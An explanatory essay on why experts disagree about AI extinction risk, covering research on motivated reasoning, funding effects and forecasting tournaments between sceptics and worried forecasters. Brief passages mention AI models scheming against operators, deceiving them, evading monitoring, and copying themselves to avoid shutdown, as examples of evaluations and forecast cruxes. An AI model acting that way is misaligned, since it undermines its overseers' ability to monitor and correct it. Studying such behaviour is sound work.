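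Both teams have nevertheless said or done things that suggest their views depend on evidence. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says that his framework is correct unless something like self-improving AI causes a sudden break with the past, which at least specifies what could prove him wrong. However, the decisive evidence might arrive at the same time as the danger. The *AI 2027* team has moved its forecasts in both directions. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, tracked when team members expected an AI system to match the best programmers at the leading companies. Their dates moved later during 2025, and in early 2026 Kokotajlo and a co-author, Eli Lifland, moved theirs earlier again. People who only wanted to alarm the public would have had little reason to postpone their dates, though no one on the team abandoned the view that superintelligence could come soon.

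### Motive stories that work in both directions

A more general weakness of explanations that rely on motives is that anyone can reverse them. If a salary can make a safety researcher exaggerate the danger, profits can make an AI developer play it down. When a developer sounds alarmed, critics can still call it advertising. In *The men building AI want us to fear it. We should*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) suggest that Amodei, Altman and Musk may have selfish reasons for supporting calls to slow AI down, but also warn that ignoring the danger could be catastrophic.

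Selection could also bias both groups. It may leave safety researchers more worried than the evidence warrants, but if worried forecasters leave forecasting to work on AI safety, those who remain will be less worried than the evidence warrants. Both could be happening, and neither is evidence of how dangerous AI is. Critics can also make similar arguments about almost any other subject. For example, they have accused climate scientists of raising the alarm to win grants, though the planet has in fact warmed.

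Explanations that attribute people's views to their interests seem stronger than they are, because the same interest can be used to explain opposite views. Suppose a critic says that an executive called AI safe because he owns shares in an AI company, but would also have blamed the shares if the executive had called AI dangerous. The critic's explanation fits both statements equally well, so the one the executive made isn't evidence that the shares influenced him.

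A critic who explains beliefs by motives can avoid this objection by predicting who will believe what before anyone collects the answers. For example, the critic could predict that employees with more than $1 million in AI shares will give lower probabilities of extinction than colleagues in similar jobs who own none, and that the gap will widen when the shares rise in value. If the shareholders turn out to be more worried than their colleagues, the prediction has failed, and the critic can't rescue the theory by arguing afterwards that fear is good for business.

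Existing data allow a rough version of this test. Koçak and colleagues found that podcast guests from industry were less likely to be pessimistic about AI than other guests, even when discussing the same topics. This fits the theory that companies play down the danger and is the opposite of what the advertising theory predicts. Field's industry participants also agreed more strongly than academics that the risks are overstated (3.57 to 3.27), but there seem to have been only about 14 of them, too few to distinguish that gap from chance.

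The podcast result is better evidence, but it has at least two possible explanations that don't involve self-interest. People who think AI is safe may be more willing to build it, and those who build it may know things that reassure them. A better test would compare people who have similar knowledge and chose similar work but have different amounts to gain, or follow the same people as their stakes change.

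The view that people honestly disagree about evidence also has to be testable, because a sympathetic observer can attribute any probability estimate to a reasonable starting point, just as a hostile one can attribute it to a motive. A testable version would predict, for instance, that people who picture AI as a tool will give low estimates wherever they work. Field's survey can't separate the two accounts, because the experts who pictured AI as an uncontrollable agent were also more likely to be safety researchers. A strong prior can also make a person treat new evidence in much the same way as a strong motive would.

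## Whether a motive can be told apart from a different starting belief

Suppose two people read the same reports about AI, and one ends up at a 20% chance of catastrophe and the other at 0.1%. They may have started from different priors and updated them by Bayes' rule, or each may have believed what they wanted to believe. The political scientist Andrew Little showed in *How to Distinguish Motivated Reasoning from Bayesian Updating* (2025) that these explanations can predict exactly the same beliefs, whatever evidence arrives. When they do, nobody can tell which explanation is right by looking at what the two people believe or how they react to news.

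### Why the two explanations match

To allow for a person's wish to believe or reject a claim, the rule for Bayesian updating needs one more number:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio × motive factor

The motive factor is 1 for someone who doesn't care which answer is true, above 1 for someone drawn to the claim, and below 1 for someone who would like to reject it. Multiplying by this factor makes sense if people want to be right as well as comfortable. In *The Distortion of Related Beliefs*, Little imagines a person who picks the conclusion with the highest score, where the score is the logarithm of the conclusion's probability given the evidence, plus a bonus for how much she would like it to be true. Because the probability is in logarithms, adding the bonus has the same effect as multiplying the probability by a constant.

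Take a claim with prior odds of 1 to 99, a probability of 1%, and evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5. An unbiased person ends up with odds of 5 to 99, or about 4.8%. Someone with a motive factor of 5 ends up at 25 to 99, or about 20%, and someone with a factor of one fiftieth ends up at about 0.1%. But two unbiased people with different priors would give the same answers:

| Reasoner | Prior | Motive factor | Belief after the evidence |
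|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 1% | 1 | 4.8% |
| Drawn to the claim | 1% | 5 | 20% |
| Unbiased, higher prior | 4.8% | 1 | 20% |
| Averse to the claim | 1% | 1/50 | 0.1% |
| Unbiased, lower prior | 0.02% | 1 | 0.1% |

The order of multiplication makes no difference, so an observer can always treat the motive factor as part of the prior. Further evidence doesn't help tell them apart. If a new experiment has a likelihood ratio of 3, both people at 20% move to 43%, and both people at 0.1% move to 0.3%.

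These figures are close to the medians in the 2023 debate, which were 20% for the worried group and 0.12% for the sceptical group. Expressed as odds, those medians differ by a factor of about 200. Different priors, different motives or any mixture of the two could produce that whole gap. The groups' failure to converge after eight weeks doesn't show which explanation is right.

A motive that acts only once, like a prior, matters less as evidence accumulates. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, point out that people with different motives of this kind will eventually agree if they learn enough. For example, five independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would multiply everyone's odds by 243, taking the person at 0.1% to about 20% and the person at 20% to about 98%. A few more results like these would bring them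 close together. For AI risk, though, that much evidence might not arrive before any catastrophe.

Somebody who dismisses a well-run study may not have the motive that critics often infer, because even an unbiased person should doubt a source that reports something she considers improbable. If her bathroom scale shows that she gained ten kilos overnight, she will conclude that the scale is broken. Similarly, a researcher who thinks AI systems cannot have goals has reason to suspect a flaw in an experiment where one schemed against its operators, and a researcher who expects scheming has reason to suspect a flaw in a reassuring experiment.

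A motive to hold one belief can also affect a person's other beliefs. In one of Little's examples, a reader who likes a politician sees a newspaper report that she abused her office, and concludes that the newspaper is biased. He has no feelings about the newspaper, but distrusting it lets him keep his opinion of the politician. An engineer who wants her company's model to be safe might similarly decide that its outside evaluators are incompetent. But a reader with good prior evidence that the politician was honest would also distrust the report.

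The problem affects whole theories as well as individuals. *Motivated Reasoning and Democratic Accountability* (Little, Schnakenberg and Turner, 2022) models elections in which voters' beliefs depend partly on what they would like to believe. The model also describes voters who reason without bias but have different preferences or information.

### Experiments that separate motives from priors

An investigator who measures people's beliefs before giving them evidence, and controls how informative that evidence is, can work out what an unbiased person with the same starting beliefs would conclude. For example, if she tells participants that a message is right two times in three, the message should double the odds of whatever it supports. A motive would show up as a larger change after good news than after bad.

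Some of these experiments found that people learned more from good news than from bad, while others found no difference. Participants usually change their minds too little in both directions, which makes a small effect of motives hard to detect. Measuring people's beliefs first also can't reveal whether a motive had already shaped them. To learn whether working at an AI company makes people less worried, for instance, an investigator would want their estimates of the risk from before they applied.

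Assigning motives at random is more powerful, because it spreads people with different starting beliefs evenly across the groups. In 1995 Linda Babcock and colleagues gave pairs of students documents from a real lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sought $100,000 from a driver, and had one student represent each side. Each student privately predicted what a judge would award and earned a bonus for accuracy. The two sides' predictions differed by about $18,600 on average when students learned their side before reading the documents, and by about $6,900 when they learned it afterwards.

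An unbiased reader who has all the same information should reach the same conclusion regardless of what she learned first. Little and Nunnari used this principle in a study of about 1,500 Americans, who each considered three proposed state laws. Participants read four pieces of information about each law and then wrote an argument for or against it, with the side chosen at random. Those who learned their side only after reading were 7.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for the law if they had to defend it than if they had to attack it. Learning the side first widened this gap by another 4.7 points.

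Participants' opinions had already begun to shift while they were reading, and this early shift accounted for about half of the extra effect. This suggests that they took in the information differently when they knew what they would have to argue. A motive that changed only their starting beliefs could not have caused that difference. But participants showed no clear tendency to remember convenient facts better than inconvenient ones, so it is uncertain exactly how they treated the information differently.

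Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, designed a test for motives that people already have. A participant first answers a factual question, such as how much violent crime changed after a country admitted refugees, with a number that she thinks is equally likely to be too high or too low. A computer then picks a source at random, either True News, which always tells the truth, or Fake News, which always lies. She receives a message from that source saying that the answer is above or below her number, and she estimates the chance that the message came from True News.

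Because she has just called the two directions equally likely, neither message gives her any reason to trust the source more. Its likelihood ratio is 1, whatever her politics or prior beliefs. Only the motive is left to change her answer:

odds that the source is truthful = odds before × 1 × motive factor

About 1,000 Americans took the test on nine political topics, including crime, climate change and gun laws. On average, they thought a message that suited their party was 9 percentage points more likely to come from True News than one that didn't. The gap appeared on eight of the nine topics and was larger among stronger partisans. Trust in messages on neutral topics fell between the two. Thaler repeated the experiment a year later with new participants and got the same main results. People also trusted false messages that reinforced their mistakes more than true messages that corrected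 them.

This is good evidence that political motives affect judgement, but the effect is much smaller than the gap over AI risk. A gap of 9 points around an even chance corresponds to a motive factor of about 1.2 for welcome news and its reciprocal for unwelcome news. A factor of 5 would require nine distortions of that size, all in the same direction, and a factor of 50 would require more than twenty. Someone who spends years reading arguments about AI could accumulate that many if the bias acts afresh each time. Nobody knows whether it does, and Thaler's participants were judging news sources, not the claims themselves.

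Nobody has given this test to people who study AI risk. The questions could be about related facts, such as how often a particular model tried to evade monitoring in a published evaluation, but not about extinction itself, because the experimenter has to know the right answer. If safety researchers put more trust in messages that the rate was higher than their guess, while company engineers put more trust in messages that it was lower, motives would be the most likely explanation. The result still wouldn't show how much those motives contributed to the difference in their estimates of catastrophe.

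### Does group identity bend the judgement of clever people?

The best-known argument that group loyalty distorts reasoning comes from Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale. In a 2013 experiment, he and his colleagues showed 1,111 Americans a table of results from an imaginary trial of a skin cream. Among patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Among those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. The improvement rate was lower with the cream (75%) than without it (84%), but the cream looks effective because more of the patients who used it got better.

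Kahan's team showed some participants a table of results for a skin cream, and showed others the same numbers presented as data on whether banning concealed handguns reduced crime. For some participants in each group, the team switched the column headings, which reversed the correct answer. People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream table, but on guns their skill helped mainly when the right answer suited their politics. The most numerate partisans were 45 percentage points more likely to read the gun data correctly when it supported their side than when it didn't, compared with 25 points for less numerate partisans.

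Kahan explained this as identity-protective cognition. One citizen's mistake about gun control has almost no effect on policy, but she could lose her friends' respect by disagreeing with them, so she has good reason to use her intelligence to defend the group's view. If he is right, the AI dispute is likely to have the same problem, because people on every side are unusually good with numbers and many of their friends share their opinions.

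Kahan later defined the bias more exactly in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*. Someone reasoning well judges the strength of a piece of evidence, or its likelihood ratio, by standards that tend to lead towards the truth. In politically motivated reasoning, the person's group membership determines the likelihood ratio they give the evidence. Kahan distinguished this from confirmation bias, in which their prior belief determines it. The two are easy to confuse because people often get their prior beliefs from their group. In *Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm (PMRP)*, he also warned that someone's failure to change their mind doesn't prove a motive is responsible.

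Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argued in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (2020) that the usual experiments can't distinguish between these possibilities. An experimenter can randomly assign which way the gun data points, but not which party a participant belongs to or what she already believes about guns. A result that suits a Democrat's politics usually also fits her prior beliefs. A participant who had read several sound studies showing that gun bans work would have reason to check a table suggesting the opposite more carefully, even if she didn't care what her friends thought.

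The same researchers tested the claim about intelligence in *Bayesian or biased?* by comparing people's final beliefs with those an unbiased reasoner would have reached. They found little evidence that people who scored higher on a test of analytic thinking were more biased by their politics. Those people ended up closer to the unbiased answer.

Some of the bias in Kahan's task may also come from what people choose to report. Khanna and Sood (2017) extended the task and offered some participants a small payment for accurately reporting what they had learned. Part of the partisan gap came from people who had understood the data but gave the answer that favoured their side. A forecaster or professor who answers an anonymous survey about AI could do the same, since they face no penalty if their estimate of extinction by 2100 is wrong.

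Later results don't fully support either side. Researchers have found it easier to reproduce partisan bias than the extra bias among numerate people. *Sorting Fact from Fiction* (2026) reports that people with higher cognitive ability judge news better overall, including news that contradicts their own positions, but are more biased on some topics. Motivated reasoning was stronger on complex topics and weaker among people who trusted institutions. AI risk is complex, and many people in the debate distrust the other side's institutions, so these findings give more reason to worry about motivated reasoning there than the average result does.

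Other researchers who disagreed about political bias have designed tests together. In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes*, Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025) started with 44 ways of measuring mental rigidity, and the only one they all accepted was how far people move towards new evidence. They asked Americans to rate claims, such as that the economy does better under one party, then showed them university research supporting those claims. Across two studies with 6,181 participants, 54% to 68% of people moved towards the evidence, depending on the topic, while 11% to 25% moved away from it.

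Political extremism made very little difference. Even the strongest association was about 1.5 points, on a scale from −100 to 100, for each standard deviation of extremism. The experiment didn't separate motives from starting beliefs, but it does count against the view that evidence can't change committed partisans' minds. It would be worth knowing whether the same holds for people who put AI risk at 1% or 99%, who have usually thought about their positions for much longer than survey participants have.

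Little and Nunnari also used their test of order to look for identity-protective reasoning. In a separate study, they showed 1,500 Democrats and Republicans real proposed laws that had supporters in both parties, and chose at random whether to name supporters from a participant's own party or from the other one. Endorsement by a participant's own party raised support by about 12 percentage points, more than twice the effect of reading a reason in favour instead of a reason against. But the endorsement had the same effect whether people saw it before or after the reason. If loyalty had changed how they read the reason, the endorsement should have had a larger effect when it came first.

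People may have taken their party's endorsement as information about the laws' merits, which an observer could mistake for tribal bias. However, these laws weren't already part of the parties' identities, whereas most of Thaler's topics were. A position on AI risk is probably like the unfamiliar laws for most of the public, but more like Thaler's topics for a long-standing member of LessWrong or a scholar who has spent years criticising it.

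Researchers still disagree about whether anyone has manipulated partisan motives cleanly enough to tell their effects apart from those of different starting beliefs. Merola argues in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that nobody has. There is firmer evidence that having to argue for a side biases people than that belonging to a group does. This matters for the debate over AI because its best-known commentators defend their opinions in public for a living.

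### Experts with a side to defend

Even people practised at arguing can persuade themselves. Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele studied experienced debaters at international competitions, where the organisers assigned sides at random. Debaters came to believe facts that favoured their assigned side and grew more confident in its case. The effects were smaller than in laboratory studies, but they persisted after an hour of hearing the opposing arguments and when the reward for accurate answers was ten times larger.

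These debaters were randomly assigned their sides, so they couldn't have chosen the ones they already believed. The experiment therefore gives a good reason to suspect that speaking for a position on AI risk strengthens belief in it, whether the speaker is an executive, a campaigner or a critic. It doesn't show by how much, because debaters switch sides in the next round, while someone who has written a book about human extinction may defend the same conclusion for decades. But people with that much at stake also have more time to discover their mistakes.

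Researchers' politics can also influence their statistical results. In *Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, George Borjas and Nate Breznau studied a project in which 158 researchers in 71 teams used the same data to test whether immigration affects public support for welfare programmes. The researchers had stated their views on immigration policy beforehand. Their 1,253 statistical models gave estimates ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive. Teams that favoured immigration tended to find that it increased support for welfare, and teams that opposed it tended to find the reverse.

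The differences came partly from how the teams set up their analysis, for example which countries and years they included. Other participants also gave lower marks to the methods of teams with strong views in either direction, which makes it less likely that those teams had simply used their knowledge to choose better methods. But nobody assigned the researchers their politics, so the comparison can't completely separate a wish for a particular answer from a sincere expectation of it. Politics also explained only a little of the variation in results. In an earlier analysis of the project, Breznau and a large group of colleagues could explain less than 5% of that variation.

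Experiments on AI systems leave researchers similar freedom. Researchers studying whether models deceive their operators must choose the instructions, the incentives to deceive and the behaviour that counts as deception, and another team could reasonably choose differently. A study could give worried and sceptical teams the same model and question, and see whether their answers differed in the expected direction. That would test judgements about current systems, but estimates of the probability of extinction also depend on many forecasts for which no such data exist.

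Money has a clearer effect in medicine, where researchers have compared thousands of studies. In a 2017 review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that a product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 60% of the other studies found a benefit, for example, about 76% of the sponsored ones would.

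Ordinary quality checks did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies were about as careful as the others on most standard measures, and better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment. Companies can improve their results in other ways, by testing a drug against a weak dose of its competitor, measuring an outcome that the drug is likely to improve, or leaving disappointing studies unpublished. They may also sponsor drugs that they have good reason to think will work, which would produce favourable results without any bias.

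When trials compare two companies' drugs directly, the results are harder to explain without a motive. In 2006, Stephan Heres and colleagues reviewed comparisons of newer schizophrenia drugs and found that about 90% of company-sponsored trials favoured the sponsor's own product. In one company's trials, its drug did better than a rival's, but in the rival's trials it did worse. Two drugs can't each be better than the other in the same respect, so different prior knowledge is a poor explanation for the pattern as a whole.

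The closest parallel in AI to a drug company's trial is a company's evaluation of its own model, where the company chooses the tests and gains if the model passes. Readers have good reason to expect those results to be somewhat flattering. The medical evidence applies less well to estimates of catastrophe, because a drug company always benefits from a favourable trial, whereas an AI company might benefit from either reassuring or alarming estimates. Also, no one can compare estimates of extinction with a later, independent trial.

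### How funding can shift a field of honest scientists

Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner, in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017), showed that a funder can bias a field's results without biasing any individual scientist. In their model, scientists test a treatment, share their results and revise their beliefs. Every scientist is honest, but they use different methods, some of which tend to make the treatment look better than it is. A company that sells the treatment funds scientists whose methods produce results that favor it. The funding lets them run more experiments, and newcomers tend to learn from the most productive scientists.

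A simplified example shows how quickly this can work. Suppose 50 scientists use a method that finds a benefit 70% of the time, and another 50 use one that finds a benefit 30% of the time. If each runs one study, half of all the studies find a benefit. If a company then funds the first 50 to run three studies each while the others still run one, the share rises to 60%. If the next generation adopts each method in proportion to the number of studies that used it, 75% of scientists will use the favourable one. With the same funding, 66% of their studies will find a benefit, even though no scientist has changed a method, misreported a result or believed anything because of the money.

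Holman and Bruner took their historical case from heart medicine. After a heart attack, some patients have irregular heartbeats that are associated with sudden death. Many cardiologists therefore judged drugs by whether they suppressed those beats, and several drugs did so very well. Industry supported the researchers who used this measure, and their careers flourished. In 1989 a large trial that counted deaths found that 7.7% of patients taking two of the drugs had died, compared with 3.0% of those taking a placebo. The earlier researchers could all have been sincere, even though their measure was a poor guide to whether the drugs saved lives.

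Holman and Bruner argued that paying for independent research could make the problem worse. If a public agency gives grants to the scientists with the best publication records, it will favour those whom industry has already made productive. The agency would need to correct for this, for example by reserving money for other methods.

AI safety shares several features with the model. A few donors pay for much of the work, MATS and similar programmes train newcomers under established researchers, and people in the field use very different methods. A donor who sincerely wants to reduce catastrophic risk will tend to fund people who think the risk is worth studying, and those people will then write more of the papers and train more of the students. Dan Hendrycks describes much the same process within the field when he complains that Anthropic and its associated grantmakers made mechanistic interpretability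 too popular. Selection could equally work in the other direction in a computer science department whose industrial sponsors prefer research on making AI models more useful.

The model doesn't establish how much any of this has happened. The company in the model always prefers one answer, whereas Coefficient Giving has also paid sceptics to argue their case. In medicine, researchers can count the studies each funder supported and compare their results, but an estimate of AI risk may come from a forum post that nobody funded. Holman and Bruner do show why proving that everyone is sincere wouldn't rule out the influence of funding. Even if every safety researcher and sceptic reasoned from their own prior without any motive, the number of people on each side would still partly reflect who had money to hire them. Heart researchers discovered their mistake by counting deaths, but nobody can check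 estimates of the risk of human extinction that way.

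## What forecasting experiments show

Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction against the outcome, but researchers can bring together people with very different forecasts, pay them to argue, and record who changes their mind. If people disagree mainly because they haven't heard each other's evidence, their forecasts should move closer. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include Philip Tetlock, tried this with 169 people in 2022 and 22 people in 2023, and the gap between forecasts hardly closed either time.

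### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, who specialised in AI, nuclear weapons, climate change, biology or threats to humanity in general. They forecast all of these dangers, first alone and then in teams, and could win prizes for explanations that helped other people forecast better. Because forecasts about 2100 could not be checked for decades, the organisers also asked participants to guess what other forecasters would say about distant events, and rewarded accurate guesses.

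The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. Neither group changed its forecasts much after four months of discussion.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues point out in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) that experts gave higher chances of extinction than superforecasters did for every threat, including nuclear war and disease, but that the difference was much larger for AI. People who already fear a danger may be more likely to study it. That could explain why experts gave higher estimates in general, but it doesn't explain why the difference was so much larger for AI.

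Ties to EA might explain the disagreement between the experts and the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended an EA meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the tournament partly compared people inside and outside one movement. However, the 42% covers experts of every kind, not just AI experts, and attending a meetup is a weak tie. Comparing AI experts who had attended with those who hadn't would be more informative, although even that couldn't show whether the meetups had made anyone more worried. The superforecasters also took the subject seriously. When the organisers asked both groups how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the threats, both gave AI the largest share.

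Some participants blamed the format for the lack of movement. Damien Laird wrote that his team posted fewer comments as the months went by. Peter McCluskey had spent so much time on LessWrong that he had almost forgotten that intelligent people could think recent AI was mostly hype, and he hadn't prepared an answer to them. His experience suggests that members of a close community may not know which of their arguments outsiders need to hear.

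In 2025, Karger and colleagues offered a less flattering explanation. They suggested that people may have changed their views so little because they were looking for evidence that confirmed them, especially on questions so distant that a wrong forecast would not soon embarrass them. Such small changes would be more puzzling if people were weighing evidence by Bayes' rule. Consistent with this explanation, participants who believed strongly in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

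The difference between long-range and short-range forecasts could also reflect when people expect the danger to arrive. Someone who expects superhuman AI to arrive around 2045 and kill everyone will give a high chance of extinction by 2100 and almost none by 2025, whether or not she fears embarrassment. An experimenter could test for embarrassment by telling a random half of the participants that their short-range forecasts will be published under their names, then checking whether their forecasts are more moderate than those of the other half.

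The overestimates are harder to dismiss, because participants had months to learn what others thought and a reward for guessing it correctly. Someone whose friends mostly put the risk at 20% could easily misjudge the opinions of a wider group. This would be a distortion caused by community, and it could happen even if nobody wanted AI to be dangerous. But people can misjudge others' opinions without being wrong about AI, and people in all sorts of groups overestimate how much others agree with them.

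### Eight weeks with the other side

The 2023 experiment involved fewer people, gave them much more time and covered a single subject. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together under agreed rules to find out why they disagree. During the tournament, the eleven sceptics had all put the chance of AI causing extinction below 1%. They had also impressed the organisers or other participants with their reasoning. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts.

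For the worried group, the organisers wanted people likely to give a probability above 10%. They started with recommendations from Open Philanthropy's staff, then looked more widely among AI safety researchers and at research groups such as Rethink Priorities and Epoch AI. The initial size of the gap therefore reflects how the organisers chose people, but the experiment could still test whether the gap would last.

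The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, during which they tried to summarise each other's views. The sceptics also read essays by Holden Karnofsky arguing that this could be the most important century in history, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. The worried side therefore had more chances to persuade than the sceptics did.

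| Chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 | Sceptical group | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

"Catastrophe" here meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. At the end, the most worried sceptic put the risk at 2%, close to the 2.4% given by the least worried member of the other group. The sceptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so it isn't clear that they became more concerned as a group.

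Six worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Five sceptics raised theirs and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error. Half of the 22 participants therefore moved towards the other side, but not always because of the other side's arguments. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were starting to respond. Three of the six who became less worried cited that response, including one who went from 60% to 30%. Only one cited something close to a sceptic's argument, a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared.

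Simple misunderstanding probably does not explain the lack of movement. In a final survey, participants named the three best arguments on each side, and Rosenberg and colleagues compared the answers. The worried group correctly reported the sceptics' views that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for danger is mostly theoretical. The sceptics correctly reported the worried group's views that AI is improving quickly, that alignment is difficult, and that competition could make companies careless.

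A reader who replied to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the worried group's case left out the claim that humanity will survive only if many things go right. This could matter because the claim puts the burden of proof on people who expect survival, but the full report quotes only one participant who made it. People can also summarise an opposing case perfectly without giving it any weight, so the survey is stronger evidence against ignorance than against bias.

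The accusation of groupthink also came up during the experiment, when one sceptic, asked for the best arguments for low risk, wrote that the worried team "spends too much time in silos that lack ideological diversity". Yet the groups agreed about more than their headline estimates suggest. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI will outperform humans at more than 95% of economically important mental work, and the median worried participant gave 88%. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI will do severe damage within the next thousand years, such as causing extinction, halving the population or making life miserable, and the median worried participant gave 40%.

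The two groups differed most on timing. The worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450. People who dismissed the danger out of loyalty to their own group would probably not have given a 30% chance of disaster over any period. Several sceptics called even a 1% risk high. The institute has not explained why the sceptics expect AI to surpass people at most mental work this century but to take another 350 years to displace humans.

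Another reader argued that the result should count against the worried group. In this reader's view, an argument that fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records is probably not good enough, and the worried participants had more to lose by admitting that, since many had built their lives around the problem. The point about having something to lose is fair, but it also applies to the sceptics. Superforecasters are known for distrusting dramatic stories and starting from how often similar things have happened. A large move towards 20% would have meant abandoning that habit on the subject where others were watching them most closely.

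Temperament could also explain part of the gap. The sceptics tended to spend longer on each question and to meet their deadlines, and some early reviewers guessed that the worried group was more open to new experiences. Each group had only eleven people, so this evidence is weak. If temperament does matter, the same personality might lead someone both to join an unusual movement and to accept an unusual argument, without either causing the other.

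### Questions that might change their minds

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and made forecasts on the most promising ones. For each event, participants gave the chance that it would happen, usually by 2030, and the chance of an AI catastrophe if it did. The organisers then calculated what each person should believe if it didn't happen, using a basic rule of probability:

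current estimate = (chance of the event × estimate if it happens) + (chance of no event × estimate if it doesn't)

For example, someone whose estimate is 25%, and who would lower it to 6% if an event with a 20% chance happened, should raise it to about 30% if the event doesn't happen. The rule also limits how much a sceptic can expect to change. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% cannot consistently give herself more than a 10% chance of later reaching 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. The small movements that sceptics expected therefore follow partly from their low starting estimates and needn't be a sign of stubbornness.

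One of the best cruxes was whether METR, or another organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would find by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. Learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average.

The METR question is more useful than it looks in percentage points. If the answer were yes, the median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1% and the median worried participant would be at 25%, so the gap would still be about 24 points. But the worried group's odds would be about 33 times the sceptics', down from more than 300 times at the start. The average effect is small mainly because the sceptics gave a yes only a 1% chance, while the worried group gave it 25%.

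The groups were mostly uncertain about different things. Both gave a 5% chance that by 2030 most people who had thought carefully about alignment would agree on a theoretical solution. If that happened, the worried group's median forecast would fall to 2%, but the sceptics' wouldn't change, because they had never found the theoretical case for danger convincing. The sceptics cared more about whether anyone would develop technology capable of killing everyone.

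Of the questions due to be settled by 2030, each group's most informative one asked whether people like themselves would change their minds. One question was whether at least three of five well-known alignment researchers (Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah) would say they had halved their estimates of the risk. The other was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would put the risk of extinction at 5% or more.

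| Event by 2030 | Group | Chance of the event | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment researchers halve their estimates | Worried | 20% | 6% | 32% |
| Alignment researchers halve their estimates | Sceptical | 3% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Superforecasters reach 5% | Worried | 30% | 28% | 17% |
| Superforecasters reach 5% | Sceptical | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the numbers in a row may not fit the rule exactly. Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that both groups trust authorities similar to themselves much more than authorities similar to the other side. The worried group looks somewhat more open, since it would react if superforecasters changed their views, while the sceptics would ignore such a change among alignment researchers.

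That comparison is a little unfair to the sceptics. A researcher who halves an estimate of 20% still gives 10%, which is a hundred times the median sceptic's figure, so sceptics could respect the researcher and still have little reason to change their own estimates. But the superforecasters would have to raise their median more than tenfold, a change large enough to get anyone's attention.

The answers could reflect pressure to conform or information from peers, and Rosenberg and colleagues think information is more likely. If people whose judgement you trust have changed their minds by 2030, they have probably learned something surprising, even if you can't yet guess what. Similarly, a passenger who sees several pilots refuse to board a plane has reason to worry without knowing what they noticed.

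The numbers in the table support this interpretation. If superforecasters went to 5%, the sceptics would go only to 1%, when copying their peers would take them to about 5%. If alignment researchers halved their estimate, the worried group would lower its own from about 25% to 6%, when copying would only roughly halve it, as though it expected very good news to be the cause. And if superforecasters rose to 5%, the worried group would move further away from them, to 28%, because it would be treating their alarm as evidence about AI rather than as a number to imitate.

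None of this shows that conformity is rare in practice. Few people would predict that they will change their minds to please their friends, so asking them about their future beliefs is a poor way to detect conformity. A better test would be to tell participants what their peers now think, vary whether those peers had seen new evidence, and compare private answers with those given in front of the group.

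The gap could last for a long time even if people use their peers only as a source of information and feel no pressure to conform. If each side learns a little from its own experts and almost nothing from the other's, both could read the same news, consult the people they trust and remain as far apart as before. Friendships and workplaces would still matter, because they influence whose judgement a person comes to trust.

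### How often do opponents and audiences change their minds?

A version of the 2023 study appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates: Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration*, according to Wharton's faculty page *Philip Eyrikson Tetlock*. Adversarial collaboration has shown limits in other fields too. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) questioned 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 such projects, most of them in psychology and economics. About 34% reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify either way.

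No scholar said that the results had favoured the other side, and five complained that their opponents hadn't moved far enough. One person who had refereed several projects had never seen anybody change their mind entirely, but said the results hadn't justified it because they tended to show that both sides had exaggerated. Everyone who replied had finished or nearly finished a project, so scholars who quarrelled and gave up are missing, and the true rate of agreement is probably lower.

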